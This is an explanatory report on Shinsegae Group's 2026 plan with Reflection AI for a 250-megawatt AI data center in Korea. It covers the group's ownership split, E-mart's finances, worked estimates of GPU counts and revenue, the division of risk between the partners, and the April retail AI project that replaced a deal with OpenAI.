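# Shinsegae Group's plan for an AI data center with Reflection AI

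## The two companies and the basic terms

On 16 March 2026, in San Francisco, the South Korean retail group Shinsegae and the American company Reflection AI signed a memorandum of understanding to build a 250-megawatt AI data center in South Korea with Nvidia processors. They planned to form a joint venture by the end of the year. By early December 2026, they had not announced the venture's formation, a site or a price.

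Shinsegae gave an update on its progress in September, when its chairman, Chung Yong-jin, went to Washington for the launch of an American training program in advanced manufacturing. The partners were still working on the joint venture and choosing a site, according to *Shinsegae chairman joins US AI supply chain push in Washington* (Lee, 2026).

### Shinsegae

Shinsegae is a chaebol, a large Korean business group controlled by its founding family. The family is a branch of Samsung's founding family. Lee Myung-hee, who was Shinsegae's general chairwoman when its present division began, is a daughter of Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul. The group runs department stores, hypermarkets (very large stores that sell groceries and household goods), shopping malls, hotels, online shops and an information technology business. It has also been a local partner for foreign brands entering Korea, including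 Starbucks and Marriott.

Reflection AI's *Reflection and Shinsegae Group to Build Korean Sovereign AI Factory* (2026), the press release that the two partners issued on the day of the signing, dates Shinsegae's spin-off from Samsung to 1991. It does not specify whether that was the year the management split or the year the law began treating Shinsegae as a separate group, which can come years later in Korea. Either way, Shinsegae is no longer a Samsung company, and Samsung Electronics, which makes memory chips for AI processors, is not its sister firm.

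Shinsegae is now being divided as well, and this division bears directly on the data center. In October 2024 the group announced that it would separate its hypermarkets from its department stores, with each business under one of Lee Myung-hee's two children. Chung Yong-jin, the elder, took charge of E-mart, the country's largest hypermarket chain. His sister, Chung Yoo-kyung, had led the department-store company, Shinsegae Inc., since becoming its president in December 2015. According to KED Global's *Shinsegae Group splits E-Mart, department store with executive reshuffles*, she then went straight to the top post without first serving as vice chair, which people in the industry considered rare.

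In press accounts of the data center, "Shinsegae" means Shinsegae Group and its chairman, Chung Yong-jin. Chung runs E-mart, while the listed company named Shinsegae belongs to his sister's side.

Ownership has slowly followed management. The Korea Times (2024) reported that in November 2024 Chung Yong-jin held 18.6 percent of E-mart, Chung Yoo-kyung held 18.6 percent of Shinsegae Inc., and their mother, Lee Myung-hee, kept 10 percent of each. Lee then sold her E-mart shares to her son. The Korean business daily Asiae put the sale at 2,787,582 shares for 76,800 won each, or 214.1 billion won in total. The purchase would bring his stake to about 28.6 percent. A good deal of his own wealth therefore depends on how E-mart spends its money, though other shareholders own most of the company.

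A legal separation also requires approval from the Fair Trade Commission, Korea's antitrust authority. Relatives who want their businesses to count as independent groups must bring their holdings in each other's companies within limits of 3 percent for a listed company and 10 percent for an unlisted one. According to the Korean business daily Edaily, the main remaining obstacles in August 2026 were Shinsegae Inc.'s stake in a development project at Uijeongbu Station and the two sides' joint ownership of SSG.com, the online retailer they created in 2019 by merging their web shops.

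On 1 December SSG.com split in two. It kept the grocery business that works with E-mart's stores, while a new company took Shinsegae Mall, which concentrates on fashion, luxury goods, beauty and home goods. The owners did not change. *한 지붕서 두 법인으로…SSG닷컴 쪼갠 신세계의 계산* (구, 2026) reported that E-mart holds 65.11 percent of both companies and Shinsegae Inc. holds 34.89 percent. Each side therefore remains far above either limit. An exchange of shares would be the obvious remedy, but neither side has announced a method or a date.

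This matters for the data center because the two halves have very different means. In the first nine months of 2026, E-mart's sales were four times those of Shinsegae Inc., but its operating profit was only a third as large (선, 2026, *계열분리 앞둔 정용진 회장···AI·호텔·할리우드 담고 '탈유통' 승부*). That means E-mart earned roughly a twelfth as much operating profit per won of sales. Investors seem to take a similar view. E-mart's side has more assets, but the listed companies on the department-store side are worth more in total (선, 2026, *지분 정리만 남았다···계열분리 막바지 온 이마트·신세계*).

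The data center appears to be a project of the E-mart side of Shinsegae Group, the poorer of its two halves. This is an inference, because the March announcement names only the group as the partner and no particular company within it. Chung Yong-jin is the project's public face. Reflection AI's release describes the group as a business of hypermarkets, real estate, hospitality, information technology and e-commerce, and omits the department stores. No (2026), in *Shinsegae backs Bezos' Prometheus amid AI investment spree*, explained that Pacific Alliance Ventures, the American venture capital arm through which the group invests in AI companies, is part of E-mart and overseen by Chung. 김 (2026), in *정용진의 '12조 베팅', AI·콘텐츠·호텔로…이마트 자금력이 시험대*, counted the data center among the new ventures that will test E-mart's ability to raise funds.

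Chung also plans to take more formal responsibility for that side of the group. In June 2026, while the group faced a controversy over marketing at Starbucks, he said he would become chief executive of both E-mart and its real estate affiliate, Shinsegae Property. Kim (2026), in *'E-Mart and Shinsegae Property' to Be Managed Directly*, reported that the E-mart appointment would wait for the year-end executive reshuffle and expected E-mart to add a registered director in the process. Registered directors sit on the board that votes on large investments and are legally accountable for its decisions.

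### Reflection AI

Misha Laskin, the chief executive of Reflection AI, and Ioannis Antonoglou, its chief technology officer, founded the company in 2024 after working at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Its staff include people who worked on Google's Gemini models and on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading players of the board game Go. The company aims to build advanced AI models that anyone can download. Chinese developers are strong in this field, according to the Korean technology outlet DigitalToday. Reflection AI raised $2 billion from Nvidia and others in October 2025, five months before the signing. It had no record of building data centers. Under the memorandum, it would supply chips, models and engineering, and Shinsegae would find the land, power and financing.

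### The vocabulary of the plan

A *memorandum of understanding* is a signed statement of what the parties intend to do. Companies sign one when they agree on the outline of a deal and want to announce it before settling the price, ownership or legal form. It usually does not bind them to complete the deal, although particular clauses, such as those on confidentiality, may be binding. The 250 megawatts, the Nvidia processors and the joint venture all come from an agreement of this kind, so they are plans.

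The partners call their proposed data center a "sovereign AI factory". Nvidia promotes the term *AI factory* for a data center that trains and runs AI models, as distinct from one that mostly stores files or hosts websites. *Sovereign* AI is AI that a country can run and control on its own territory, though people disagree about how much control that requires. The partners want to use the data center to offer an AI cloud, which would let Korean companies and government agencies rent computing power and models over a network instead of buying the machines themselves.

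Engineers first designed *GPUs*, or graphics processing units, to draw images on a screen, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. AI models need a huge amount of the same kind of arithmetic, both during training, when the model's internal numbers are adjusted step by step against examples, and when answering users. GPUs for this work have stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor to keep it supplied with data. A large model needs many GPUs working together, so they come in racks, tall cabinets that also hold ordinary processors and networking equipment.

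Those internal numbers are the model's parameters, or weights, and an *open-weight model* is one whose developer lets others download them. A Korean hospital or ministry could run an open-weight model on machines in Korea, adjust it with its own data and keep using it even if the developer changed its terms or shut down. With a closed model, the customer sends each request to the developer's service and never has a copy of the model. Press reports often call Reflection AI's approach "open source", which is less accurate. The weights alone do not show what data or methods produced them, so a user can run and modify an open-weight model but not rebuild it.

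The *megawatt* (MW), the most confusing of these terms, measures the rate at which a site uses electricity. One megawatt is a million watts, and 1,000 megawatts make a gigawatt. The Korea Times' *Shinsegae teams up with US tech firm* (2026) gave the project "an annual capacity of 250 megawatts of electricity", which cannot be right because a rate has no yearly total. The release itself gives the capacity as 250 megawatts, without "annual", as does w.media's *Shinsegae Group joins hands with Reflection AI to build sovereign AI factory* (2026).

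What does have a yearly total is energy, the rate multiplied by the time. A site that drew 250 megawatts without a pause would use

250 MW × 8,760 hours = 2,190,000 megawatt-hours

in a year, or about 2.2 terawatt-hours. Real consumption would be lower whenever some of the machines stood idle. For a sense of scale, DigitalToday, relaying a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, compared 250 megawatts to the electricity use of a small American city.

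Developers describe data centers in megawatts because the electricity supply limits what a site can hold, while the chips may change with each generation. For example, in July 2026 the Korean internet company Naver announced with Nvidia and the investment firm Brookfield that an AI factory at its Sejong data center would start at 200 megawatts instead of 55 (NAVER, 2026).

### How many GPUs 250 megawatts could power

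The partners have published no number of GPUs, but a short calculation gives the order of magnitude:

N = P / (overhead factor × power per GPU)

Here N is the number of GPUs and P is the power available. *Power per GPU* has to include each GPU's share of the power used by everything else in the rack, such as ordinary processors and network switches. The *overhead factor* is the site's total electricity use divided by the electricity the computers use. It is always above 1 because cooling and power conversion also use electricity.

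The result depends on what the 250 megawatts cover, which the partners have not said. If the figure is for the whole site, part of the power goes to overhead. If it is for the computers alone, all of it reaches the racks, the factor in the formula becomes 1, and the site needs a grid connection larger than 250 megawatts.

Take 2 kilowatts per GPU and an overhead factor of 1.3. Both are round assumptions for illustration, not specifications from Nvidia or the partners. On the whole-site reading,

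N = 250,000 kW / (1.3 × 2 kW) ≈ 96,000 GPUs.

On the other reading the same power would run 125,000 GPUs, and the site would draw 325 megawatts in total. The assumption about each GPU matters even more:

| Assumed power per GPU, with its share of the rack | If 250 MW is the whole site (factor 1.3) | If 250 MW is the computers alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 kW | about 128,000 | about 167,000 |
| 2 kW | about 96,000 | 125,000 |
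| 3 kW | about 64,000 | about 83,000 |

The plan therefore implies roughly 60,000 to 170,000 GPUs, and outsiders can't narrow that range much until the companies name a chip. A data center with fewer GPUs isn't necessarily weaker, because newer GPUs tend to draw more power than older ones and do much more computation with it. A site with 64,000 recent GPUs could well outperform one with twice as many from an earlier generation.

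The GPUs would not all arrive at once. Reflection AI said in its release that the project would go ahead "in phases", but gave no size or date for any of them. If the first phase were 50 megawatts, a figure chosen only for illustration, the numbers in the middle row of the table would fall to about 19,000 GPUs on the whole-site reading and 25,000 on the other.

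## Shinsegae's retail business and American investments before March 2026

Shinsegae plans to apply AI to ordering, pricing and stock control, but these uses would require few of the data center's tens of thousands of GPUs, so the group would have to sell most of the computing power to others. A major reason for its interest in that business is that sales have stopped growing at E-mart, its hypermarket chain.

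### E-mart's results and competitors

E-mart's consolidated accounts cover its own stores and its subsidiaries. Operating profit is what remains of sales after running costs, before interest and tax.

| Year | Sales (billion won) | Operating profit (billion won) | Operating profit as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 29,472 | −47 | −0.2% |
| 2024 | 29,021 | 47 | 0.2% |
| 2025 | 28,970 | 323 | 1.1% |

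The 2023 figures come from *이마트 (139480) 2Q25 Review* (이, 2025), an analyst's note from the brokerage Hanwha. The later figures come from the same analyst's May 2026 note, *이마트 (139480) 1Q26 Review* (이, 2026).

E-mart's operating profit rose 584.8 percent in 2025, according to BizHanKook's *Shinsegae's Bet on AI Infrastructure* (2026). The percentage is so large mainly because E-mart had barely broken even the year before. In 2019, its operating profit had fallen 67.4 percent to 150.6 billion won, according to Yoo's *Emart Reports Operating Profit of 150.6 Billion KRW Last Year*. That implies a profit of about 460 billion won in 2018, so even after its 2025 recovery, E-mart earned about 30 percent less than in 2018, on much larger sales.

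The recovery has also kept falling short of forecasts. In August 2025 Hanwha's analyst expected E-mart to make an operating profit of 566 billion won that year, but it made 323 billion. The same analyst cut the forecast for 2026 from 634 billion won in May to 446 billion by August (이, 2026, *이마트 (139480) 2Q26 Review*).

Some of the improvement came from outside the grocery business. E-mart's consolidated operating profit in the third quarter of 2025 rose by 39.7 billion won from a year earlier, according to its investor presentation, *2025년 3분기 실적* (이마트, 2025). Profit at E-mart's own stores fell by 9.3 billion won. The hypermarkets did worst, while the warehouse stores and small supermarkets improved. The largest gain among the subsidiaries, 34.8 billion won, came from the property developer.

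Online shops now take more than half of Korean retail sales. Samil PwC's *위기의오프라인유통업* (2025) describes store-based retail as in structural crisis and attributes the shift to online shopping to fast delivery, low prices and convenience. Korean stores' strongest online competitor is Coupang, a New York-listed company that keeps its own stock and delivers much of it overnight. It overtook E-mart in annual sales in 2023.

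Shinsegae's department-store business still increased its revenue by 5.5 percent in 2025, to 6.93 trillion won, and made an operating profit of 480 billion won. Asia Economy's *Shinsegae Nears 7 Trillion Won in Sales... Department Stores Hit Record Performance* attributes these results to luxury goods and foreign customers. The department stores' sister company, E-mart, is more exposed to competition from Coupang because it sells mostly everyday goods, for which price and delivery matter more.

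### The record online

Shinsegae responded to online competition by planning a new online company. The group wanted more than 1 trillion won for the company, and in 2018 it reached a preliminary agreement on the funding with BRV Capital Management and another foreign investment firm, YTN reported. Shinsegae went on to create SSG.com.

SSG.com has not become a profitable rival to Coupang. It made an operating loss of 117.8 billion won in 2025 and another 29.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (유, 2026, *정용진은 미래사업, 김홍극은 현장*). The 2025 loss was more than a third of E-mart's consolidated operating profit that year. In June 2026 E-mart and Shinsegae Inc. decided to buy the 30 percent of SSG.com that financial investors still held (박, 2026, *신세계·이마트, SSG닷컴 FI 지분 전량 인수*), and the two companies now carry its losses without outside shareholders.

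E-mart also owns a large stake in Gmarket, an online marketplace it bought from eBay in 2021. Shinsegae later put Gmarket into Grand Opus Holding, a joint venture with China's Alibaba that also includes AliExpress's Korean business. Chung became the first chairman of the venture's board in November 2025. E-mart stopped including Gmarket's results in its consolidated accounts because of the venture, but Gmarket still needed money. In October 2026 E-mart announced that it would put another 287 billion won into Apollo Korea, a holding company through which it invests in Gmarket, according to 이데일리's *이마트, G마켓 경쟁력 강화 위해 2870억원 출자* (2026). That amount is nearly nine-tenths of E-mart's operating profit for 2025.

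This history is mixed evidence about the data center. Shinsegae has shown that it can turn a preliminary agreement into a working company and that it is willing to form a joint venture with a foreign technology business. But it has twice spent heavily to enter a market where a specialist was ahead, and it is still paying for both attempts. An AI cloud would similarly require large spending at the start and face established competitors.

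### Shinsegae I&C and Shinsegae Property

The group's IT company, Shinsegae I&C, already ran a data center in Gimpo, west of Seoul, which draws power from two substations, according to Data Center Map's directory entry *Shinsegae I&C Data Center*. In its first sustainability report, Shinsegae I&C (2023) listed one data center among its Korean sites, along with its headquarters and a campus in Busan.

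On its *Data Center* web page, Shinsegae I&C advertises duplicated power equipment, a building raised eight meters against floods, and a power usage effectiveness (PUE) below 1.4. PUE is the overhead factor in the GPU estimate above. With a factor of 1.4 instead of the assumed 1.3, the middle estimate for a 250-megawatt site would fall from about 96,000 GPUs to about 89,000. The company also rates the building "Tier III+". The usual scale runs from Tier I to Tier IV without plus grades, and it measures how well a site keeps running through repairs and faults, not its computing capacity.

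A company that runs such a site learns about backup power, security and maintenance. An AI data center adds other problems, most obviously heat. Nvidia sells racks that hold 72 GPUs. At the 2 kilowatts per GPU assumed earlier, one rack would draw 144 kilowatts, many times what a rack of ordinary business servers needs. Fans alone can't remove that much heat, so operators pipe liquid to the chips. The operator also has to keep thousands of GPUs working together on a single job, which is a different task from hosting a retailer's payment systems.

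I&C also sells cloud services. In February 2026, three weeks before the signing in San Francisco, it launched Spharos One with the American software company Nutanix. Spharos One is a subscription-based private cloud, which reserves computing resources for each customer. In 신세계그룹 뉴스룸's *신세계아이앤씨, 뉴타닉스 기반 구독형 프라이빗 클라우드 서비스 '스파로스 원' 출시* (2026), the group says the service can cut the total cost by up to 25 percent compared with a system that the customer builds. BizHanKook cites Spharos One and an AI platform that I&C planned for office workers as reasons to see the data center as an extension of existing work. That is fair as far as customers go, since I&C already sells computing to Korean companies and some of them might buy more.

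Shinsegae Property, which develops the Starfield shopping malls and leases space in them to tenants, has experience finding large sites, obtaining permits and overseeing construction. A data center requires the same work, but it needs far more electricity than a mall. The group also has a builder, Shinsegae Engineering & Construction, but its weak results helped pull down E-mart's profit in the second quarter of 2026.

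Shinsegae's experience as a mall developer will help the joint venture less the further it moves from leasing space. Some data center owners provide only the building, power and cooling, and their tenants bring the computers, which is similar to running a mall. Shinsegae and Reflection AI have a more ambitious plan for what they call a "full-stack" AI factory, in which they would own the computers and also sell cloud services and custom AI systems.

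### Pacific Alliance Ventures

Shinsegae was also buying shares in American AI companies through Pacific Alliance Ventures (PAV), which E-mart's American retail holding company, PK Retail Holdings, set up in 2024. E-mart took full ownership of PAV's parent company in January 2026, gaining direct control of PAV two months before the memorandum. Chung chairs PAV. *이마트 VC 투자 80%가 AI…정용진의 빨라지는 투자시계* (김 and 강, 2026) reports that about 20 of the 25 companies in PAV's portfolio work on AI.

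The companies are varied, and few have an obvious connection with supermarkets. Groq designs chips for running trained AI models, and Cast AI helps companies reduce their cloud computing costs. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab. Science Corp. makes devices that connect computers to the brain, and Hadrian works in defense and aerospace manufacturing.

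The best-known investment came after the memorandum, in June 2026, when PAV put its own capital and money from a fund it manages into Prometheus. Jeff Bezos and the former Google executive Vik Bajaj founded the company in November 2025 to automate the design and manufacture of complex products. Prometheus raised $12 billion in June 2026 at a valuation of $41 billion, according to No. Shinsegae has not disclosed how much it invested, citing an agreement with the fund's general partner, the firm that manages the fund's investments.

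Reflection AI is also in the portfolio, but 김 and 강 list it without a date or an amount. If PAV invested well before the memorandum, the group had time to study the company as a shareholder before choosing it as a partner. An investment around March 2026 or later would look more like part of the same deal.

Being both shareholder and partner can create a conflict of interest, because Shinsegae would gain a little from anything that enriches Reflection AI, including a high price charged to their own joint venture. A simple case gives the scale. Suppose each partner owns half of the venture, and PAV owns a fraction *s* of Reflection AI. The venture overpays Reflection AI by 100 won. Each partner loses 50 won through its half of the venture, which leaves Reflection AI 50 won ahead, and PAV's share of that gain is 50*s*. Shinsegae's net result is

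−50 + 50*s* = −50(1 − *s*) won.

With a 1 percent stake, Shinsegae would lose 49.5 won for every 100 won overpaid, so a small shareholding gives it almost no financial reason to accept a bad price. The example leaves out taxes and the outside investors in PAV's fund, and the partners have not announced how they would divide the venture.

The effect on judgment is harder to measure. Chung chairs the fund that invested in Reflection AI and leads the group that chose it as a partner, so he might be slow to conclude that the choice was wrong. But shareholders can sometimes see accounts and plans that a customer would not. Nvidia also has two roles, as an investor in Reflection AI and as the maker of the GPUs the venture would buy.

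### Chung Yong-jin's American contacts

Chung met Laskin of Reflection AI in the United States in December 2025. They discussed working together and using Reflection AI's technology in Shinsegae's main businesses, according to BizHanKook. At the signing three months later, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, posed for photographs with both men. In September 2026, Chung attended the Washington launch of Foundry School, a State Department training program. During the visit, he discussed cooperation between South Korea and the United States on AI supply chains, according to the group's account in ZDNet Korea.

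Unnamed people in the industry believe that Chung personally steers the group's Silicon Valley deals through what No calls a "high-level US network". The meetings above fit that impression but don't confirm it. Lutnick's presence is good evidence that the Commerce Department wanted to promote the agreement, but it isn't evidence that Chung's contacts won Shinsegae the project or any special terms.

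### A source of growth or a gamble

Shinsegae describes these investments as a search for growth. An official told No that the group invests in AI companies to find partners for its businesses early and to secure "new engines for the future". In his New Year's address, Chung called 2026 a year of renewed growth, and he described the Reflection AI agreement as a foundation for the group's future. 조 (2026), in *글로벌 투자 늘리는 신세계그룹···국내유통업 뛰어넘는다*, attributes both the data center and a planned $500 million hotel venture with the developer OKO Group to weak consumer spending and stagnant store sales in Korea.

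The possible revenue is large enough to interest a company whose sales fell by 0.2 percent in 2025. Take the middle estimate of 96,000 GPUs, and suppose customers rent them 70 percent of the time at $2 an hour. Both the price and the rate of use are assumptions for illustration. Then

96,000 × 8,760 hours × 0.7 × $2 ≈ $1.2 billion a year,

or about 1.8 trillion won at 1,500 won to the dollar. That is about 6 percent of E-mart's 2025 sales, from one site. Whether any of it would be profit depends on the price of the GPUs and how quickly they lose value.

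김 and 강 see Shinsegae as following other large retailers. They cite Amazon, which is investing in Anthropic and OpenAI; Walmart, which uses warehouse robots and AI shopping assistants; and Carrefour, which set up an €80 million venture fund in 2022. The comparison fits PAV, which resembles Carrefour's fund, and the AI that Shinsegae plans to use in its shops, but it only weakly supports the case for a data center. Of the three, only Amazon has a major business selling computing power, and it started that business two decades ago with a large engineering staff of its own.

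Doubts about the plan are mild. BizHanKook asks in its headline whether Chung's "big gamble" will pay off, but considers the plan fairly feasible because of I&C's cloud business. Its reservations concern the site, power, permits and financing, which are all undecided. Hanwha's analyst headed the May 2026 note on E-mart with a remark that growth in the core business mattered at that time, which is a view about priorities rather than a judgment on the data center.

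There is more evidence that Shinsegae lacks the experience than either of them gives. The group has run one conventional data center, and its two large online ventures have needed repeated support. The executives now in charge of E-mart come from retailing. In October 2026 the group named Chung as E-mart's chief executive, a post he last held 13 years earlier, alongside Kim Hong-geuk, a specialist in merchandising and sales, according to *정용진 신세계 회장, 13년 만에 이마트 복귀* (유, 2026). 유 expects Chung to handle AI and other long-term investments while Kim runs the shops. Reflection AI has no record of building data centers either.

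## The agreements of March and April 2026

Reflection AI made the first approach in December 2025, when Misha Laskin visited Chung Yong-jin in Florida to propose working together, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Shinsegae Group to Build Korea's Largest AI Data Center*. Chung had attended a Christmas dinner given by US Vice President J.D. Vance before the visit. For Shinsegae's main businesses, they considered an AI agent that Reflection AI was still developing, which takes a goal, plans the steps, carries them out and corrects its own results. The agreement they signed in March 2026 was mostly about a data center, and the retail project followed in April.

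### The signing in San Francisco

The signing took place in San Francisco at the National AI Center, which the US Commerce Department had opened that day to oversee its program for exporting American AI. 최 (2026) reported in *신세계, 미국 정부 AI 수출 1호..국내 최대 규모 AI 데이터 센터 건립* that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, came to the signing from the center's opening ceremony. Some accounts date the signing to 17 March because it was already the next day in Korea.

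The official photograph shows Laskin, Chung and Lutnick with Ioannis Antonoglou of Reflection AI and Lim Young-rok, head of Shinsegae's management strategy office. Lutnick called the partnership a "historic milestone" for Korea's government, businesses and customers and promised to actively support the project. In their joint release, the partners claim to have the support of both governments, but no Korean official is in the photograph.

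### Who supplies what

The release describes the division of work in one sentence, which the table below breaks down by item. The right-hand column lists the most obvious risk in each item. These risks are analysis, not terms the partners announced.

| Item | Partner responsible | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | Reflection AI | Nvidia delivers late, or delivers too few |
| AI models | Reflection AI | Customers prefer another developer's models |
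| Design and running of the equipment | Reflection AI | Faults leave expensive GPUs idle |
| Land | Shinsegae | The site costs too much, or residents oppose it |
| Building | Shinsegae | Construction overruns, or the cooling doesn't suit the GPUs |
| Power | Shinsegae | The grid connection comes late or is too small |
| Permits | Shinsegae | Authorities refuse them or take years |
| Financing | Shinsegae | Revenue doesn't cover the loan payments |

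The release does not specify who would run the equipment. Oladimeji (2026), in *Shinsegae Group, Reflection AI to Build 250MW AI Data Center*, reported that Reflection AI would design and operate the data center, as did Digital Today's *Shinsegae Group kicks off two-track AI strategy with agents and infrastructure*. In April, however, Shinsegae said the two companies would operate it jointly. Both accounts could be true if Reflection AI ran the computers and Shinsegae managed the building and its power supply. The contract would then need to specify who compensates a customer when a cooling failure shuts down the GPUs.

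It is hardest to tell who will pay for the GPUs. Reflection AI is to supply them, but Shinsegae is to arrange the financing, and GPUs are usually the most expensive part of an AI data center. Reflection AI might buy them and rent them to the joint venture, in which case it would bear the loss when newer GPUs made them less valuable. Or it might only negotiate with Nvidia while the venture pays, in which case the venture and whoever had financed it would bear that loss.

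On paper, Shinsegae carries more of the risk, partly because it has to spend first. It needs land, a grid connection and a building before any GPU can run, and it can't move those elsewhere if the project fails. It could sell them, and there might well be a buyer for a site with a large grid connection, but the price would depend on the market. Reflection AI can offer its models to customers in other countries at little extra cost, and it can redirect GPUs it has not yet delivered.

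Each partner also depends on the other's timing. For every trillion won that Shinsegae borrowed at 5 percent, a rate assumed for illustration, a year's wait for GPUs would cost 50 billion won in interest. That is about 15 percent of E-mart's operating profit in 2025. If the GPUs arrived before the power was ready, they would lose value in storage as Nvidia released faster ones.

The joint venture could change this balance considerably. Partners in a jointly owned company normally share its losses in proportion to their stakes, regardless of whose work caused them. If the venture borrowed in its own name and Shinsegae gave no guarantee, the lenders would also bear part of the loss. If the lenders required E-mart to guarantee the debt, most of the risk would return to Shinsegae.

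### What the partners left open

The partners did not name any customers or give a price, a site or their shares in the joint venture. Shinsegae planned to form the venture before consulting government agencies and local authorities in detail.

The supply of GPUs is less certain than it sounds. Shinsegae said the project could be so large because Reflection AI had secured GPUs, and 최 reported that Nvidia was to supply them. The announcement also cited Nvidia's investment in Reflection AI as a sign that deliveries would go smoothly, but it gave no quantity or delivery date. The investment gives Nvidia a reason to help Reflection AI, but doesn't oblige it to supply the company before the many larger customers that want the same GPUs.

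### The planned services

Shinsegae wants to become a leading Korean provider of AI cloud services. Besides renting out computing power and models, the venture would build "customized AI models and systems" (fnnews, *An AI-Centric Business Overhaul, a Fresh Challenge for Shinsegae*, 2026).

A bank that wanted help with loan applications could start with a copy of an open-weight model on the venture's machines. Engineers would change some of the model's weights by training it further on the bank's past applications, then test it on applications it had not seen. Loan officers would use it over a private connection. The bank would pay for the training, the computing power its staff used and perhaps maintenance. The applications and the altered weights could stay in Korea.

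Digital Today named finance, healthcare and the public sector as likely customers because they have strict security requirements. This is a reasonable guess, but it isn't evidence of demand. A bank could instead run an open-weight model in its own data center or in another Korean company's cloud. Shinsegae's own companies may be the easiest customers to win, and people in the industry expect affiliates across the group to take part, according to *How Shinsegae chief is retooling a retail giant* (No, 2026).

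Korean companies and agencies would need models that work well in Korean. Neither the joint release nor Shinsegae's fuller Korean announcement promises a model trained specially for the language. In these announcements, "customized" means adapted to a customer's purposes. The venture or its customers could adapt an open-weight model by training it further on Korean text, without asking Reflection AI to rebuild it. They would need good text, computing time and people to check the results, and the partners have not assigned that work to anyone.

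The plan to build in phases limits how much the partners could lose. They could open the first phase, see how much of it customers rent, and order newer GPUs for later phases. Phasing saves less on land and power, because before building the first phase the partners need a site large enough for the last one and a grid connection that can be expanded to supply it. Phasing also means the venture could operate for years at a fraction of 250 megawatts.

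### The claim to be Korea's largest

Shinsegae said in March that the data center would be far larger than any other AI data center built or planned in Korea. Many news reports repeated this. The partners' English release gives the 250-megawatt figure but not this comparison.

BizHanKook checked it against other projects:

| Data center | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Naver, Sejong | 270 MW planned, after expansion in phases |
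| Shinsegae and Reflection AI | 250 MW planned |
| Pacific Sunny, Yongin | 100 MW of incoming power, 64 MW for the computers |
| Samsung SDS, Gumi | 60 MW planned |
| Macquarie and Gabia, Ansan | 40 MW planned |

fnnews adds to these an AI data center of about 100 megawatts that SK Group and Amazon Web Services are planning in Ulsan. Shinsegae's plan was smaller than Naver's but more than twice the size of each of the others.

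Shinsegae could answer that Naver's site is a general data center with AI equipment in only part of it. That answer has some merit, since the AI factory at Sejong is to reach only 200 megawatts by 2028, even after its planned enlargement, according to NVIDIA (2026). But "largest AI data center" would then mean the one with the most power for AI, which is narrower than most readers would assume.

The comparison also depends on whether each figure counts only the computers or all the incoming power. The Yongin data center can be listed at 64 megawatts by the first measure or 100 by the second. If Shinsegae's 250 megawatts were for the computers alone, its whole site would draw about 325 megawatts at the overhead factor assumed earlier, more than Naver's 270 if that figure is for the whole site. If the 250 megawatts covered the whole site, Naver's site would be larger.

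BizHanKook's own description of the project as "one of the largest" among recently announced AI data centers in Korea was safer in March. Other Korean groups have since begun larger projects, but in November No was still calling Shinsegae's the largest of its kind.

### The rise in Shinsegae I&C's shares

Investors reacted by buying shares in Shinsegae I&C, the group's IT company. The shares closed on 17 March at the highest price the Korean exchange's daily limit allowed. At 9:15 the next morning they were trading at 27,950 won, up another 23.67 percent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Shinsegae I&C Soars Over 23%*.

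The figure of 23 percent therefore leaves out the previous day's gain of about 30 percent, the most the exchange allows in a day. On the morning of 18 March the price was 5,350 won above the previous close, which implies a close of 22,600 won and a price of about 17,400 won before the news. The shares had risen by about 60 percent in little more than one day of trading. But the 18 March price was recorded 15 minutes after the market opened, when buyers often push a share above where it ends the day.

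I&C was a plausible pick for investors because it runs the group's existing data center and sells cloud services, but the March announcements gave it no part in the project. The joint venture might hire I&C to run the building or sell its services, or Reflection AI might do most of that work itself. The share price shows that investors expected I&C to benefit, though they had very little information about how.

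### The April agreement on retail

Before Shinsegae settled on Reflection AI for its shops, it briefly chose OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Shinsegae Group's *신세계그룹, 오픈AI와 함께 ‘AI 커머스’ 시대 연다* (2026) shows Lim Young-rok and Kim Kyung-hoon, the head of OpenAI Korea, marking a memorandum of understanding at a Seoul hotel on 6 April. Shinsegae planned to put a ChatGPT-based shopping agent in the E-mart app by the end of the year. By 2027 it wanted ChatGPT users to be able to find E-mart's goods, pay for them and arrange delivery.

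Eleven days later Shinsegae halted the talks with OpenAI and announced a retail project with Reflection AI. An official told The Asia Business Daily that the two partners' work might overlap and that the group wanted to focus on one of them. The work did overlap, because Shinsegae had already talked in March about AI agents that would choose goods for online customers and handle payment and delivery.

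The episode shows how easily Shinsegae can leave a memorandum of understanding, which is also the form of its data center agreement with Reflection AI. But it is also a sign of commitment to Reflection AI, because Shinsegae gave up a partner with a far better-known product and a target date for adding it to the E-mart app.

The new project covers six areas of retail:

- sourcing, or finding products and suppliers
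- ordering, or deciding how much of each product to buy
- pricing
- logistics, or moving goods to shops and customers
- inventory, or keeping track of stock
- customer management, such as offers and complaints

E-mart was to go first, because it has more products and customers than any other company in the group. Laskin and his staff planned to visit Korea at the end of April to meet E-mart's working group and hold workshops with Shinsegae's managers. Digital Today's *Shinsegae Group pushes retail AI innovation with Reflection AI, halts OpenAI talks* reported that the company also expected these talks to make the data center's business model more concrete.

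The companies have not described how the system would work, but an example with invented numbers can illustrate how it might. At seven in the evening, a shop has 40 packs of sliced raw fish left, priced at 20,000 won each, and must throw away any that remain at closing time. A program uses sales from past evenings to forecast how many packs would sell at each discount.

| Discount | Packs sold | Revenue (won) |
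|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 320,000 |
| 20% | 26 | 416,000 |
| 30% | 35 | 490,000 |
| 40% | 39 | 468,000 |
| 50% | 40 | 400,000 |

The shop has already paid for the fish, so the best discount is the one that brings in the most money, which is 30 percent. Five packs go to waste, but selling them would have meant a lower price on all the others.

The discount also affects how much fish the shop should order. Suppose each pack costs it 14,000 won. A pack sold during the day at full price earns 6,000 won. With the 30 percent discount, a pack left at seven brings in 12,250 won on average (490,000 ÷ 40), a loss of 1,750. Without any discount it brings in 8,000, a loss of 6,000. A standard rule in stock control is to order enough to meet daytime demand on this share of days:

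gain per pack sold / (gain per pack sold + loss per pack left over)

The share is 6,000 / 12,000, or 50 percent, without discounts and 6,000 / 7,750, or about 77 percent, with them. The rule treats the average loss as fixed, though in practice it would grow with the number of packs left over. A shop that discounts well can therefore order more fish in the morning and run out less often. An ordering program that left out the evening discounts would order too little.

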